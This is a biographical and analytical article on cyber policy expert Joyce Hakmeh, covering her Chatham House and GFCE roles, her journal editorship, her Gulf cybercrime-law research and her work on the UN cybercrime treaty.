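# Joyce Hakmeh: career and work in cyber policy

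## Education, posts and the Journal of Cyber Policy

Joyce Hakmeh is a specialist in international cyber and technology policy. She is an associate fellow of Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, and a senior associate at Oxford Information Labs (OXIL), a firm that works on internet and technology policy. Her contributor page at the online magazine Tech Policy Press lists both posts. She was deputy director of Chatham House's International Security Programme from 2022 to 2025. She also co-edited the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, an academic journal that Chatham House runs with the publisher Taylor & Francis, from 2018 or earlier until 2025.

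Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is an independent policy institute founded in 1920. Its staff and fellows write research papers and bring officials together with outside experts. Hakmeh's field, cyber policy, covers the laws, international rules and government strategies on security, crime and state conduct in computer networks. It includes national laws against hacking and debates at the United Nations about whether one state may disable another's power grid.

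Much of her career has focused on cybercrime, meaning crime against computer systems or by means of them. Lawmakers disagree about what counts as cybercrime. Breaking into a bank's servers counts under any definition, while fraud or abusive speech that merely travels over the internet may or may not. The other recurring term is cyber capacity-building, which means helping states acquire the laws, skills and institutions they need to handle cyber threats. The Gambia, for example, asked for support through the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a body where governments, companies and experts coordinate such help. According to GFCE's *Working Group C*, the country then updated its draft cybersecurity strategy, prepared a data protection law and a cybercrime bill, and began to set up a national team to respond to computer security incidents.

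### Career

Hakmeh holds a master's degree in international law from SOAS, University of London. According to her current Chatham House biography, *Joyce Hakmeh*, she began her career in development and humanitarian policy, with employers that included the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). The biography gives no dates, countries or job titles for those years. An older EU Cyber Direct profile, also titled *Joyce Hakmeh*, mentions only a background in international law and work for the UN and other international organisations. Chatham House credits her with two decades of experience. If that figure covers her whole career, roughly ten years of it, the least documented part, came before her work in cyber policy.

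Hakmeh joined Chatham House in 2016 and held a fellowship at its Queen Elizabeth II Academy for Leadership in International Affairs in 2016–17. Her first Chatham House paper, *Cybercrime and the Digital Economy in the GCC Countries*, on the Gulf states, came out of that fellowship year. These details come from the author's note in her later paper on the same region, *Fit for Purpose?* (Hakmeh 2018).

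The fellowship is therefore the earliest dated evidence of her work on cyber policy. Her biographies give no reason why she changed fields. The 2018 note gives some idea of what she brought to the new one, as it lists the rule of law and good governance, international criminal justice and human rights among her areas of expertise, alongside cybercrime and cybersecurity. Cybercrime is probably the area of cyber policy closest to that background, since it involves criminal statutes, police powers and treaties. However, the link between her background and the move is an inference from the order of events, and Hakmeh may have had quite different motives.

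In July 2018 Hakmeh was a research fellow in what was then the institute's International Security Department, and by the end of 2021 she was a senior research fellow. An author's note from that time, in a paper by Hakmeh, Taylor and colleagues, describes her as leading the institute's cyber policy work and running capacity-building programmes in several parts of the world. When she became deputy director in 2022, her responsibilities widened from cyber policy to the rest of the security programme. According to OXIL, which gives the most concrete account of the job, she set the strategic direction of the programme's research, built and ran teams, supervised senior researchers and was responsible for the larger projects and publications.

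As deputy director, Hakmeh continued to work on cyber policy. In a paper from that period, she, Swali and Collett list her work as leading civil society engagement in UN processes on cyber issues, running simulation exercises for policymakers, building their expertise, and developing approaches to cybercrime and to diversity in cyber policymaking. She also chaired a UK-China dialogue on cyber and technology.

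Her biographical notes have described her field differently over the years. Human rights and criminal justice were prominent in 2018, but the note in her paper with Swali and Collett omits both and lists cybersecurity, cybercrime, cyber governance and analysis of how technology and geopolitics meet. Chatham House now lists cyber governance, emerging technology risk, geopolitics and international security. A short biography is weak evidence that someone has stopped working on a subject, and her later work on the UN cybercrime convention still involved criminal law. But the change matches her move from researcher with a legal specialism to manager of a security programme.

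Chatham House also writes that she "cemented the programme's status as a leading global authority" on its subjects. This is an employer's praise with no measure to support it, and it carries much less weight than the dates and titles around it.

OXIL announced her appointment as Senior Associate, Cyber and Tech Policy, in an undated notice. The notice refers to the deputy directorship in the past tense as her most recent role, so it dates from 2025 or later. OXIL says the appointment continues a "longstanding partnership". The partnership does go back some time, as Emily Taylor, who has been the firm's chief executive, edited the *Journal of Cyber Policy* with Hakmeh, and the notice's praise therefore comes from a colleague's company.

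### Posts at the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise

Hakmeh's best-documented advisory work outside Chatham House is for the GFCE. According to its *Annual Report 2022*, the forum had 183 members and partners by the end of that year, of which a little over 40 per cent were countries and 16 per cent were companies. The rest included think tanks, charities, technical associations and international organisations.

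Hakmeh joined the GFCE through its advisory board. *Proud to announce Advisory Board 2018-2020* (2018) lists her among the new members, whose term began on 1 June 2018. At the start of the term, the GFCE said the twelve-member board would give strategic guidance, advise on the content of the forum's initiatives and encourage different kinds of organisation to share expertise. The other members included people from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, the EU Institute for Security Studies and the government of Mauritius. When the GFCE (2020) presented the next board in May 2020, three of the twelve members stayed on but Hakmeh did not, so she served a single two-year term.

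By July 2018 she had also joined the forum's working group on cybercrime. The GFCE created its working groups that year, so she was a member from or near the start. The GFCE (2021) names her as chair in its annual account of the groups. She took over between the summer of 2018 and the end of 2021, but the exact date is missing. Two of her colleagues on the board also went on to lead working groups. Ian Wallace was chairing the group on policy and strategy in 2021, and Klée Aiken took over the one on incident management in 2022.

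The cybercrime group is a forum for coordination and has no authority over anyone. GFCE's *Cybercrime* explains that members discuss how to help countries write cybercrime laws, strengthen police and courts, and cooperate across borders, so that donors and trainers know what others are already doing. Chatham House is a member in its own right, along with Interpol, Europol, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and several governments and security firms.

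In 2021, while Hakmeh was chair, the group started a set of online sessions called the Cybercrime Series. The first part covered how cybercrime was changing and why it was hard for policymakers to deal with, and the second covered what capacity-building could do about it. Speakers came from Interpol, Europol, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the security company FireEye Mandiant and the non-profit Global Cyber Alliance. Because members chose the topics, the GFCE regarded the series as "a soft agenda-setting exercise" as well as a way to share knowledge. The group also drew up nine research questions and voted on which to put forward for funding. Its members took part in a briefing for Dutch diplomats on ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until they pay).

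These are modest products. In the same year, the forum's groups on strategy and on incident management published guides and frameworks that governments could use directly, while the cybercrime group's entry in the list of the year's main achievements was the launch of the series. The GFCE credits the work to the whole group, and it is unclear how much of it Hakmeh initiated. Her chairmanship is better evidence of her standing among specialists than of any particular result.

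Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo has since taken over as chair. She is a professor of law and technology at Leeds Beckett University and represented the African Union on the UN committee that negotiated the cybercrime convention, according to GFCE's *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*. She is also an associate fellow in Chatham House's Africa Programme. The handover probably came after 2022, because the GFCE's round-up of new appointments for that year includes chairs for two other groups but none for cybercrime, and lists Ifeanyi-Ajufo only as a new member of the forum's research committee.

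### The Journal of Cyber Policy

Hakmeh's longest-running post was at Chatham House's *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The journal launched in 2016, according to its own account, and RePEc, an online index of research in economics and neighbouring fields, lists the first issue under that year, with an introduction by Emily Taylor as editor. Hakmeh was co-editor by July 2018. It is not clear whether she was involved in the first two volumes.

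The journal appears three times a year and is aimed at both scholars and practitioners. According to its *About this journal* page, its subjects include cyber warfare, cybercrime, internet governance, internet access, autonomous weapons, quantum computing and the balance between privacy and national security. As editor, Hakmeh therefore regularly saw research well beyond cybercrime. Articles go through double-blind peer review, and the journal accepts about a third of submissions. Its editorial board has included academics as well as a policy director at WhatsApp, an analyst from the British Foreign Office and David Omand, a visiting professor of war studies at King's College London.

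Sources differ on her title at the journal. She was "co-editor" in her 2018 author's note, on the masthead (where Taylor was "editor") and in the GFCE's 2021 report. She also used that title when, as deputy director, she opened a Chatham House event on the global cyber workforce. Her current Chatham House biography lists her as "Editor", and OXIL lists her as "Commissioning Editor". "Co-editor" has the best support because it comes from the journal itself and from notes written while she held the post, whereas the other two titles come from retrospective accounts. "Commissioning editor" may still describe part of what she did.

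The contents pages partly show how she and Taylor divided the work. The table below lists the items with Hakmeh's name in the RePEc listing from 2019 onward.

| Issue and cover date | What Hakmeh signed | Main subjects of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2, May 2020 | Editorial introduction | Election interference, deepfakes, Chinese technical standards |
| 6.3, September 2021 | Editorial introduction, with Taylor | International rules for state conduct in cyberspace |
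| 8.2, May 2023 | Introduction from the editor | The domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones |
| 9.2, May 2024 | Opening article on the UN cybercrime convention; a piece with Faouzia Mebarki, who chaired the negotiations | Cybercrime and ransomware |
| 10.1, January 2025 | Call for articles for the ten-year issue | Encryption, local cybersecurity, cyber conflict |
| 10.2, May 2025 | Editorial | Governance of artificial intelligence |
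| 10.3, September 2025 | Editorial | Cyber norms, critical infrastructure, TikTok |

For the fourteen issues from May 2019 to September 2023, the index attributes eleven of the introductions to "The Editors", so the few attributed by name show little. In 2024 and 2025, Taylor signed the introductions to three of the six issues and Hakmeh signed the other three. By then the two seem to have been taking issues more or less in turn, despite their different titles. The May 2024 issue most clearly reflects Hakmeh's own interests, since every research article in it concerns cybercrime, ransomware or the UN treaty. Even for that issue, the signed introduction does not establish who commissioned the articles or dealt with the referees.

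The same caution applies to the journal's efforts to broaden its range of authors. In March 2023 the editorial team published a manifesto for diversity and inclusion, in which it committed to improving gender representation, widening the range of authors and reporting on progress. The first progress report came out with *Introduction From the editor* (2024), which the index attributes to "The Editors". The team had begun to approach women and non-binary researchers directly and had tried to find at least one referee from those groups for each manuscript. It had also distinguished more clearly between research articles of 8,000 words and practitioner articles of 4,000, to give experts without academic training a format they could use. A call on social media for book reviewers received almost 100 replies.

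The most ambitious part was a mentorship scheme for scholars from under-represented groups. Applicants submitted a short abstract, and an experienced mentor would help each successful applicant turn theirs into a manuscript, which would then go through the journal's normal review. Thirty-eight people applied and the team chose three.

The results are harder to judge because the editors reported a "marked increase" in the share of women writing in volume 8 but gave no figures, citing data protection rules and limits on what they had collected. They also acknowledged that the team had struggled to publish its three issues on time. Their introduction to the issue dated September 2023 went online on 17 June 2024, so cover dates from this period are at best a rough guide to when issues appeared. Hakmeh's personal role in the programme is not documented, but the programme fits with her work on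 equality and diversity in cyber policymaking at Chatham House in those years. Amrit Swali, her co-author and a colleague in the security programme, was also on the journal's editorial team.

In its biography of Hakmeh, Chatham House credits her with more rigorous peer review and with making the journal "one of Taylor & Francis's fastest-expanding policy titles". Its page on the journal uses a similar phrase and lists more than 210,000 article downloads since the launch. The journal's own page lists 123,000 downloads and views a year. Neither figure is dated, they count different things, and neither is compared with figures for other journals or for the years before Hakmeh arrived. They show that people read the journal, but not that it grew faster than its rivals or that she was the cause. The only source for those claims is Chatham House, which employed her and shares in the journal's reputation.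 The contents pages show that the journal kept to three issues a year throughout, so any growth was in readership or submissions.

Hakmeh's (2025) *Call for articles* invited contributions to an anniversary issue as the journal neared the end of its tenth volume. The one-page notice appeared under her name alone. She wrote the editorials for the next two issues, and the September 2025 editorial is the last one in the listing that she signed.

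Tim Stevens introduced the following issue, dated January 2026. He is a professor of international security at King's College London and has written widely on the politics of cybersecurity (King's College London, *Professor Tim Stevens*). He had already co-authored two pieces for the journal. His introduction comes just before a nine-page piece by Taylor, Hakmeh and Stevens, "The long view: in conversation with the former editors of Journal of Cyber Policy". The title confirms that Taylor and Hakmeh had both left their posts by then. The piece is also the most likely place to find Hakmeh's own account of her years at the journal, and perhaps of how she came to cyber policy.

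## Research papers on cybercrime and cyber resilience

Between 2017 and 2020 Hakmeh published three Chatham House papers on cybersecurity in the Gulf, two alone and one with James Shires. The Dutch foreign ministry and the UK Cabinet Office funded the project behind all three. Her later co-authored papers cover technology in the COVID-19 pandemic and how governments organise their response to cybercrime.

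### Cybercrime and the Gulf's digital economy

The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the mid-2010s their governments wanted to depend less on oil and gas, and were investing in online services and "smart" cities full of networked devices. In *Cybercrime and the Digital Economy in the GCC Countries*, Hakmeh (2017) asked whether their laws and policies could protect those plans. She drafted the paper for a workshop that Chatham House held with the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai in March 2017. According to Salem and Fiscbach's (2017) summary of the discussions, government experts from the region and beyond took part.

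The author's note in this paper describes earlier work that her later biographies leave out. She had worked on the Middle East and North Africa since 2006, including for the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. In 2015 she led an initiative on fighting cybercrime with the Lebanese Investigation Commission and the cybercrime bureau of the Lebanese police. She therefore began working on cybercrime before her Chatham House fellowship, and did so alongside investigators, which may be why she writes so much about evidence and police procedure in her Gulf papers.

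Hakmeh acknowledged that the data on the scale of cybercrime were poor. A Kuwaiti interior ministry official reported a 170 per cent rise in cybercrime from 2015 to 2016. The governor of Qatar's central bank reported a 52 per cent rise there in 2015, and Dubai's police reported a 23.5 per cent rise for the same year. There is no evidence that these officials were counting the same things, and most victims either do not notice the crime or keep quiet about it. She reasonably treated the figures as anecdotal support for the view that cybercrime was growing.

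Hakmeh compared the laws of six states against a list of what a full cybercrime law should contain: definitions, offences, investigative powers, and rules on electronic evidence, jurisdiction, international cooperation and the duties of internet service providers. She found that all six states had definitions and offences. Only Bahrain and Qatar had investigative powers specific to cybercrime, and only Qatar covered international cooperation and service providers. None had rules on electronic evidence or jurisdiction.

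Her main practical advice was about cooperation between states, because the offender, the victim and the data are often in different countries. The leading treaty was the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2001. It commits members to adopt similar offences and investigative powers and gives them channels for sharing evidence. No Gulf state had joined. In the one interview the paper cites, the executive secretary of the convention's committee told her that informal consultations could start the process of joining, although states formally join by invitation.

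Hakmeh set out three options for the Gulf states. They could start using the Arab League's cybercrime convention, which all six had signed. They could seek observer status at the Budapest Convention. Or they could rely on the UN convention against organised crime, which all six had ratified but which has no rules on preserving data.

The Arab League option is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument. Her annex shows that the Arab convention closely matches the Budapest Convention on investigative powers but adds offences against public order and morality. She objected to such offences in national laws. A year later she recommended the Budapest Convention and mentioned the Arab one mainly to point out that nobody had used it.

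### The 2018 comparison of Gulf cybercrime laws

In *Cybercrime Legislation in the GCC Countries: Fit for Purpose?* (2018), Hakmeh turned from the economy to civil liberties. She compared the six laws with what a cybercrime law normally contains, based on the Budapest Convention and similar instruments, and with the limits on speech allowed under international human rights law, especially the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR).

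| State | Year of law | Provisions beyond definitions and offences | Speech offences not found in international instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2007 | None specific to cybercrime | Yes |
| Oman | 2011 | None specific to cybercrime | Yes |
| UAE | 2012 | None specific to cybercrime | Yes |
| Bahrain | 2014 | Investigative procedure | No |
| Qatar | 2014 | Evidence and investigation, service providers, mutual legal assistance, extradition | Yes |
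| Kuwait | 2015 | None specific to cybercrime | Yes |

The third column matters because police and courts in most of these states had to handle computer evidence under general rules. In the UAE, those rules dealt with eyewitnesses and physical objects and did not cover how to collect, keep or disclose stored data. Investigators sometimes mishandled electronic evidence, and courts could not admit it. Oman's information technology authority told the UN that judges were not taking proper account of digital evidence. In Bahrain, many apparent offenders went unpunished because of gaps in the law.

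Hakmeh took much of this from secondary sources. The UAE material comes from a doctoral thesis, which reports the views of a former president of the Federal Supreme Court and of Dubai's chief prosecutor. Their agreement is good evidence that practitioners saw a problem. But the paper has no conviction rates or counts of failed cases, so it cannot show how often the missing rules let a suspect go free.

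On speech, by contrast, the laws covered too much. The Budapest Convention and its protocol criminalise a narrow range of content, chiefly child sexual abuse material and racist or xenophobic material. Five Gulf states criminalised much more. In Qatar, spreading false news that harmed the country could bring three years in prison, and passing it on, for instance by retweeting, could bring one. Saudi Arabia allowed up to five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals (about US$800,000) for content that offended public order or religious values. The UAE's cybercrime law also covered organising marches without permission.

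Bahrain's cybercrime law is the exception. A participant in the Dubai workshop explained that the country's penal code already punished this kind of speech, so the drafters did not need to repeat it. Comparing cybercrime laws alone can therefore make a state look more liberal than it is.

#### A worked example: Article 6 of Kuwait's law

Human rights bodies require any limit on speech to be set out in a clear law, to serve one of a short list of purposes, and to be necessary and proportionate. Kuwait has ratified the ICCPR, so this test binds it.

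Article 6 of Kuwait's Law No. 63 of 2015 made it an offence, among other things, to damage the country's relations with other Arab or friendly states through media campaigns. A hypothetical case would be a blogger in Kuwait who writes several posts about the treatment of migrant workers in a neighbouring country, whose embassy then complains.

The blogger could not have known beforehand whether the posts were illegal. Hakmeh points out that the provision does not explain how to measure harm to relations. The blogger would also have had to guess whether a few posts counted as a media campaign. The provision therefore fails the requirement of clarity.

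The ICCPR allows limits whose purpose is to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Friendly relations are not on the list, so a prosecutor would have to present the embassy's complaint as a matter of security or public order.

Even then, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, expects the state to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". Article 6 left that judgement to the authorities' discretion. Hakmeh's table of penalties lists a fine of 3,000 to 10,000 dinars (roughly US$10,000 to US$33,000 at the 2018 exchange rate) for speech that harms foreign policy.

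Article 6 was too broad as well as vague. It also barred people from criticising the Emir or quoting him without written permission from his office. That rule is clear, but it bans too much, because the committee regards heads of state as legitimate subjects of criticism. Clearer drafting would help the blogger, but only removing the offence would help the Emir's critics.

This part of the analysis draws on a 2015 Human Rights Watch commentary, which had already condemned the law. Hakmeh's notes also pair several of the offences with articles of Kuwait's 2006 press law. Article 6 seems largely to have extended existing press restrictions to the internet. If so, repealing it would leave the older restrictions in place.

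The example shows the law as of mid-2018, and the wording may have changed since. The law had probably not been overhauled by 2020, when Shires and Hakmeh, in *Is the GCC Cyber Resilient?*, still listed the 2015 act as Kuwait's cybercrime law and wrote that Gulf cybercrime laws "in their current form" did not serve their purpose.

#### Motives, replies and the case for revision

Vague laws also let governments add offences without going back to the legislature. During the dispute between Qatar and its neighbours in 2017, the UAE's general prosecutor announced that showing sympathy for Qatar on social media was a cybercrime, punishable by three to fifteen years in prison or a fine of at least 500,000 dirhams (about US$136,000). This is the paper's best evidence of the risk, because the prosecutor himself interpreted the 2012 law to cover speech that its drafters were very unlikely to have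 had in mind.

Hakmeh suggested that the Gulf states' cybercrime laws were mainly a response to the Arab uprisings of 2011 and social media's role in them. The timing is consistent with this in the UAE, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait, which all legislated between 2012 and 2015. But Saudi Arabia's law dates from 2007, and Oman issued its decree in February 2011, so its drafting probably began before the protests. Hakmeh also gave a less political explanation, citing heavy-handed drafting, limited expertise in the civil service and a lack of civil society groups to consult. The texts of the laws are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

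Gulf governments rejected the criticism. In 2013 Qatar's prime minister wrote to the Committee to Protect Journalists that the forthcoming law did not restrict freedom of opinion. Kuwait's justice minister said in 2015 that his country's law aimed at "responsible freedom". The prosecutions that Hakmeh cites make both assurances hard to accept. In 2016, for example, rights groups observed the trial of Sara Al-Drees under Kuwait's cybercrime law.

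She argues that better security and freer speech largely require the same legal changes. Rules on electronic evidence would help prosecutors convict hackers, and proper procedural law would also limit what the police may do with people's data. Dropping the speech offences would let the authorities concentrate on actual threats. It would also remove a possible obstacle to joining the Budapest Convention, whose members get help from foreign police. States that did not want to join could become observers or use the treaty as a model.

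The argument about evidence is the strongest of these. The claim about the Budapest Convention is less certain, as Hakmeh wrote only that the speech offences "might act as a barrier". Article 15, on which she relies, requires human rights safeguards for investigative powers and procedures, but does not directly govern which other offences a member may have. The human rights argument is also stronger for some states than for others. By her count, only Bahrain and Kuwait had ratified the ICCPR. For the others, she had to rely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a binding treaty, and the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which Oman had not joined.

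A government that saw its speech laws as essential to its survival would not find the security benefits very persuasive. Hakmeh answered that young people in the Gulf were not necessarily hostile to the establishment, and that open discussion online would help governments counter extremism. This is a political judgement that a comparison of statutes cannot confirm.

### Resilience in the Gulf states

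In the 2020 paper, Hakmeh and Shires, then an assistant professor at Leiden University, asked how the Gulf states would cope with a serious cyber incident, such as an attack on oil production or a foreign campaign to manipulate public opinion. They considered resilience, the ability to withstand disruption and recover quickly, as well as security, which aims to prevent disruption. Hakmeh was co-chair of the GFCE's cybercrime group by March 2020, according to her author's note.

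Shires and Hakmeh placed approaches to resilience on a scale from centralised, where a single body makes the decisions, to distributed, where many organisations can act and recover independently. They argued that central control works better against a coordinated influence campaign, while a distributed system copes better with break-ins because it has no single point of failure. They concluded that the Gulf states had put too much effort into controlling information and too little into helping networks recover.

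Shires and Hakmeh used a qualitative method, reading laws, strategies and regulations along with whatever data existed on how organisations behaved in practice. The data were often weak or contradictory. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, ranked Saudi Arabia 13th in the world on its 2018 cybersecurity index, but the index relies on states' self-assessments. A year earlier the Potomac Institute, a US research organisation, had judged the kingdom "insufficiently prepared in all essential elements". In a survey by Gulf Business Machines, a technology supplier, the share of firms claiming an effective security strategy rose from 58 per cent in 2015 to 79 per cent in 2017. Shires and Hakmeh used the survey but warned that the company had presented the results in a way that promoted its products.

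They gave much more evidence of centralisation, including the cybercrime laws, networks of automated Twitter accounts, telecoms companies that filter traffic for the state, and surveillance tools bought from foreign firms. In Saudi Arabia, one official reportedly headed both the national cybersecurity federation and a media group at the royal court, and used both posts to influence social media. They noted as an exception that Gulf states let citizens recommend websites for blocking, which is a distributed way of controlling information.

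Shires and Hakmeh wrote that centralisation left the states less able to deal with attacks on infrastructure, because limited resources spent on one threat are not available for the other. This link between the two halves of their argument is plausible, but it is the weak point because they gave no budgets or staffing figures and did not compare how quickly the six states recovered from real attacks. Some spyware does offer a more direct connection, since it depends on leaving software flaws unfixed, which puts everyone at greater risk.

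They advised the Gulf states to work more closely with bodies such as Europol's cybercrime centre and the GFCE, to cooperate with one another despite the dispute over Qatar, and to prepare for the risks of 5G networks, connected devices and artificial intelligence. They also repeated the call to engage with the Budapest Convention, which had appeared in two earlier papers.

The findings are the joint work of Shires and Hakmeh, though much of the material on threats to the region comes from Shires's earlier publications, and the passage on cybercrime law restates Hakmeh's work from 2018. *Cybersecurity in the GCC*, an article published by the Middle East Policy Council, gives a somewhat different history, in which the policies began with the economic need to protect a digital economy and later became entangled in geopolitics. Shires and Hakmeh put more weight on the shock of 2011. The accounts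 are compatible if the cybersecurity agencies were created for economic reasons and political fears then changed what they did.

### Technology in the pandemic

*The COVID-19 pandemic and trends in technology* (Hakmeh, Taylor et al., 2021) examined what happened when governments and businesses moved online quickly. Hakmeh wrote the introduction, and Taylor, Allison Peters and Sophia Ignatidou each wrote one of the three main chapters. Peters wrote the chapter on cybercrime, Hakmeh's own specialism. OXIL, Taylor's firm, describes the paper as "edited by Joyce Hakmeh", which fits that division of labour.

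Taylor's chapter is a case study of the UK's contact-tracing app. The government spent £11.8 million on a first version that it had to abandon. Taylor blames Apple and Google, whose systems run almost every mobile phone, for withholding access to essential technology until the UK accepted their model for storing data. She objects that two unelected companies had overruled an elected government, and this objection holds even if the companies had the better design.

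Peters considered whether the cooperation against cybercrime that began during the pandemic would last, but the authors left the question open. Ignatidou wrote about disinformation, including its use by leading politicians in democracies. The summary is pessimistic about social media companies, which would have to change their business model to fix the problem and would lose money by doing so.

In the introduction, Hakmeh placed these cases within a larger Chatham House project that tried to connect areas of technology policy governments usually handle separately. The joint conclusion called for more public trust and more cooperation within and between countries. Its recommendations were much less specific than those in the Gulf papers, and it would be hard to tell whether a government had followed them.

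### A framework for countering cybercrime

In July 2024 Hakmeh returned to cybercrime with *The Strategic Approach to Countering Cybercrime (SACC) framework*, written with Jamie Saunders, a security consultant and fellow of the Oxford Martin School (Hakmeh and Saunders, 2024). The framework is a planning tool that any country could use. It addresses a common difficulty for governments, knowing where to start and in what order to act.

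The framework has five stages:

1. Strategy development. Officials assess the country's particular risks, decide how tackling cybercrime supports its wider economic and social goals, and choose measures to match.
2. Establishing the enablers. The government passes the necessary laws, gives agencies their mandates and sets up ways for them to work with companies and other countries.
3. Establishing operational capability. Police, prosecutors and other bodies acquire skills, equipment and staff, with a balance between pursuing criminals and making potential victims harder to attack.
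4. Tasking and prioritisation. The government sets up a process for directing those resources to where they will have most effect.
5. Evaluation. Officials check what the measures have achieved and adjust the plan.

According to the conclusion of the Chatham House web edition, the whole sequence matters because countries with little money often concentrate on equipment and capabilities and neglect the rest. The Gulf states, by contrast, had money and technology but lacked the procedural laws that belong in stage two. The paper also repeats Hakmeh's earlier warning that some governments use vague cybercrime laws to censor speech.

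Some states suffer mainly from criminals based abroad, while others are home to criminals whose victims live elsewhere, and the two groups of states may give cybercrime very different priority. Hakmeh and Saunders therefore did not prescribe a single strategy for all countries. They suggested using the framework in focus groups led by independent experts, in a self-assessment by the government, or in a simulation where officials work through a crisis.

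They developed it by reviewing existing guidance, consulting a group of experts and holding a workshop for practitioners. They then interviewed cybercrime specialists from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and ran a simulation in Singapore with Interpol, based on a real-life scenario. These methods can show whether practitioners understand a tool and think it covers the right subjects, but not whether countries using it suffer less cybercrime. Measuring that would require comparisons over several years and better crime figures than most states have. The paper's introduction puts the global cost of cybercrime at $8.44 trillion in 2022, without the caution about such statistics that Hakmeh had shown in 2017.

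Others had begun to use the framework before it was published. In *Integrating gender in cybercrime capacity-building*, Emerson-Keeler, Swali and Naylor (2023) built a toolkit around four of the framework's five parts, with funding from the Canadian foreign ministry. They wrote it for Chatham House, so it shows that the framework was useful inside the institute but is weak evidence of demand elsewhere.

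The framework came closest to official use in Fiji, where the Oceania Cyber Security Centre used it in focus groups in February 2024 for an assessment of the country's cyber maturity. Hakmeh and Saunders say it helped the centre collect better data and look at a wider range of issues. They describe a benefit to the assessors, and the paper came out too soon after the assessment for anyone to judge its effect on Fijian policy. No government is known to have changed a law or adopted a strategy because of this framework or any of the earlier papers.

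## UN negotiations, dialogue with China and public commentary

While Hakmeh was advising Gulf governments to work with the Budapest Convention, Russia was arguing that the convention threatened state sovereignty and pushing for a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to draft one, despite opposition from many Western states. In a separate forum, UN members were discussing what governments themselves may do in cyberspace. Hakmeh worked on both processes for Chatham House, though the treaty was closer to her earlier research.

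### Two UN processes

The UN cybercrime convention requires its members to criminalise acts such as locking a hospital's computers and demanding a ransom. When a case crosses borders, it gives their police and prosecutors channels for preserving data, sharing evidence and extraditing suspects. It will bind the states that ratify it. Chatham House's *What is the UN cybercrime treaty and why does it matter?* (2023) pointed out during the talks that no earlier UN instrument on a cyber issue was binding.

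The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs) dealt with the conduct of states. If a foreign intelligence service shut down a hospital, for example, diplomats would ask whether it had broken international law or the voluntary norms that UN members have endorsed. The OEWG could make recommendations by consensus but could not create criminal offences or oblige police forces to cooperate. Its second cycle ended in July 2025. Its successor, the Global Mechanism on ICTs, now has its own substantive plenary meetings, according to a UN event listing.

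The two subjects overlap because some cybercriminals work for states, and because poorer countries need similar skills to deal with either threat. Chatham House wanted the treaty's technical assistance to follow shared principles such as those the OEWG had proposed. Mebarki (2023), who chaired the treaty talks and so had an interest in promoting them, told Hakmeh in *Global protection against cybercrime now within reach* that their success "could generate positive momentum" in other UN processes.

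### Hakmeh's part in the negotiations

Chatham House credits Hakmeh with leading its contributions to both processes through research, "high-level side events, and direct negotiation support". OXIL also says she drove the security programme's engagement in them. Neither organisation identifies the delegations she supported or any resulting change to a text.

The institute's involvement in the treaty talks is easier to confirm. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the committee's secretariat, holds Chatham House's submission to the fifth negotiating session, *How can the cybercrime convention adopt a strategic approach*, which concerned cybercrime capacity-building and ways to prevent its misuse. Its byline is "Cyber Policy Team", so it does not establish what Hakmeh wrote. UN participant lists or recorded statements would be better evidence of her role, but none naming her has been found. Her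 work on the OEWG is even harder to verify because the available accounts come from Chatham House and OXIL.

In one example of its support for negotiators, Chatham House invited them to a lunch discussion of lessons from the UN conventions against organised crime and corruption, and prepared a briefing paper in all six UN languages. One topic was sovereignty over data. Governments disagreed about when one state may obtain evidence stored in another, and diplomats had settled similar disputes over jurisdiction in the earlier negotiations. Such material is probably most useful to small delegations without a cybercrime specialist.

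Hakmeh's interview with Mebarki, an Algerian diplomat, is the clearest public evidence of her access. It appeared on 14 June 2023, when Mebarki was about to publish the draft treaty. Hakmeh asked how she would handle disagreements over the treaty's scope and human rights safeguards. Mebarki said she would build on common ground and offer compromises elsewhere, but did not say what the compromise on human rights would be.

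Mebarki was more forthcoming about outside organisations. She said negotiators had to hear the concerns of internet service providers, who would have to carry out several of the provisions, and that non-governmental groups knew more about victims and about threats to fundamental freedoms. She also reported that women made up 42 per cent of delegates at the previous session. When Hakmeh directly raised the risk of deadlock, Mebarki blamed rigid positions and said she was "rather optimistic".

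### Her position on the treaty

The introduction to the interview sets out a position on the treaty more fully than any other text carrying Hakmeh's name, though she may not have written all of it. It supports the convention on the condition that it includes sufficient safeguards. The convention could improve international cooperation, strengthen national police forces and even reduce the use of cybercrime laws to restrict rights. Without sufficient safeguards, it could legitimise wider government control of online content, lead to the criminalisation of free speech and undermine privacy by changing how police obtain data. The reasoning is similar to that of her work on the Gulf, where she had found that cybercrime laws needed revision for the sake of both law enforcement and rights.

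She returned to the subject in a six-page article for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *The UN convention on cybercrime: a milestone in cybercrime cooperation?* (Hakmeh, 2024). The question in the title is consistent with her conditional support the year before, but doesn't by itself establish her view. She also discussed the treaty on Chatham House's podcast *Independent Thinking* (2024), alongside Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo, Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

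Two Chatham House texts, a comment from March 2022 and the explainer from August 2023, discuss the same subjects in more detail. Hakmeh's authorship is unconfirmed, so they are evidence of the institute's analysis while she led its cyber work, and not necessarily of her own opinions.

### What a treaty could achieve, and at what risk

The case for a treaty starts from the cross-border problem that Hakmeh had described in the Gulf. Police generally need a foreign government's help to obtain data held on its territory, and that government may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. Even a willing government may act only after a provider has deleted the records. A treaty with common offences would remove that ground for refusal, and rules for preserving data quickly would reduce the risk of losing records.

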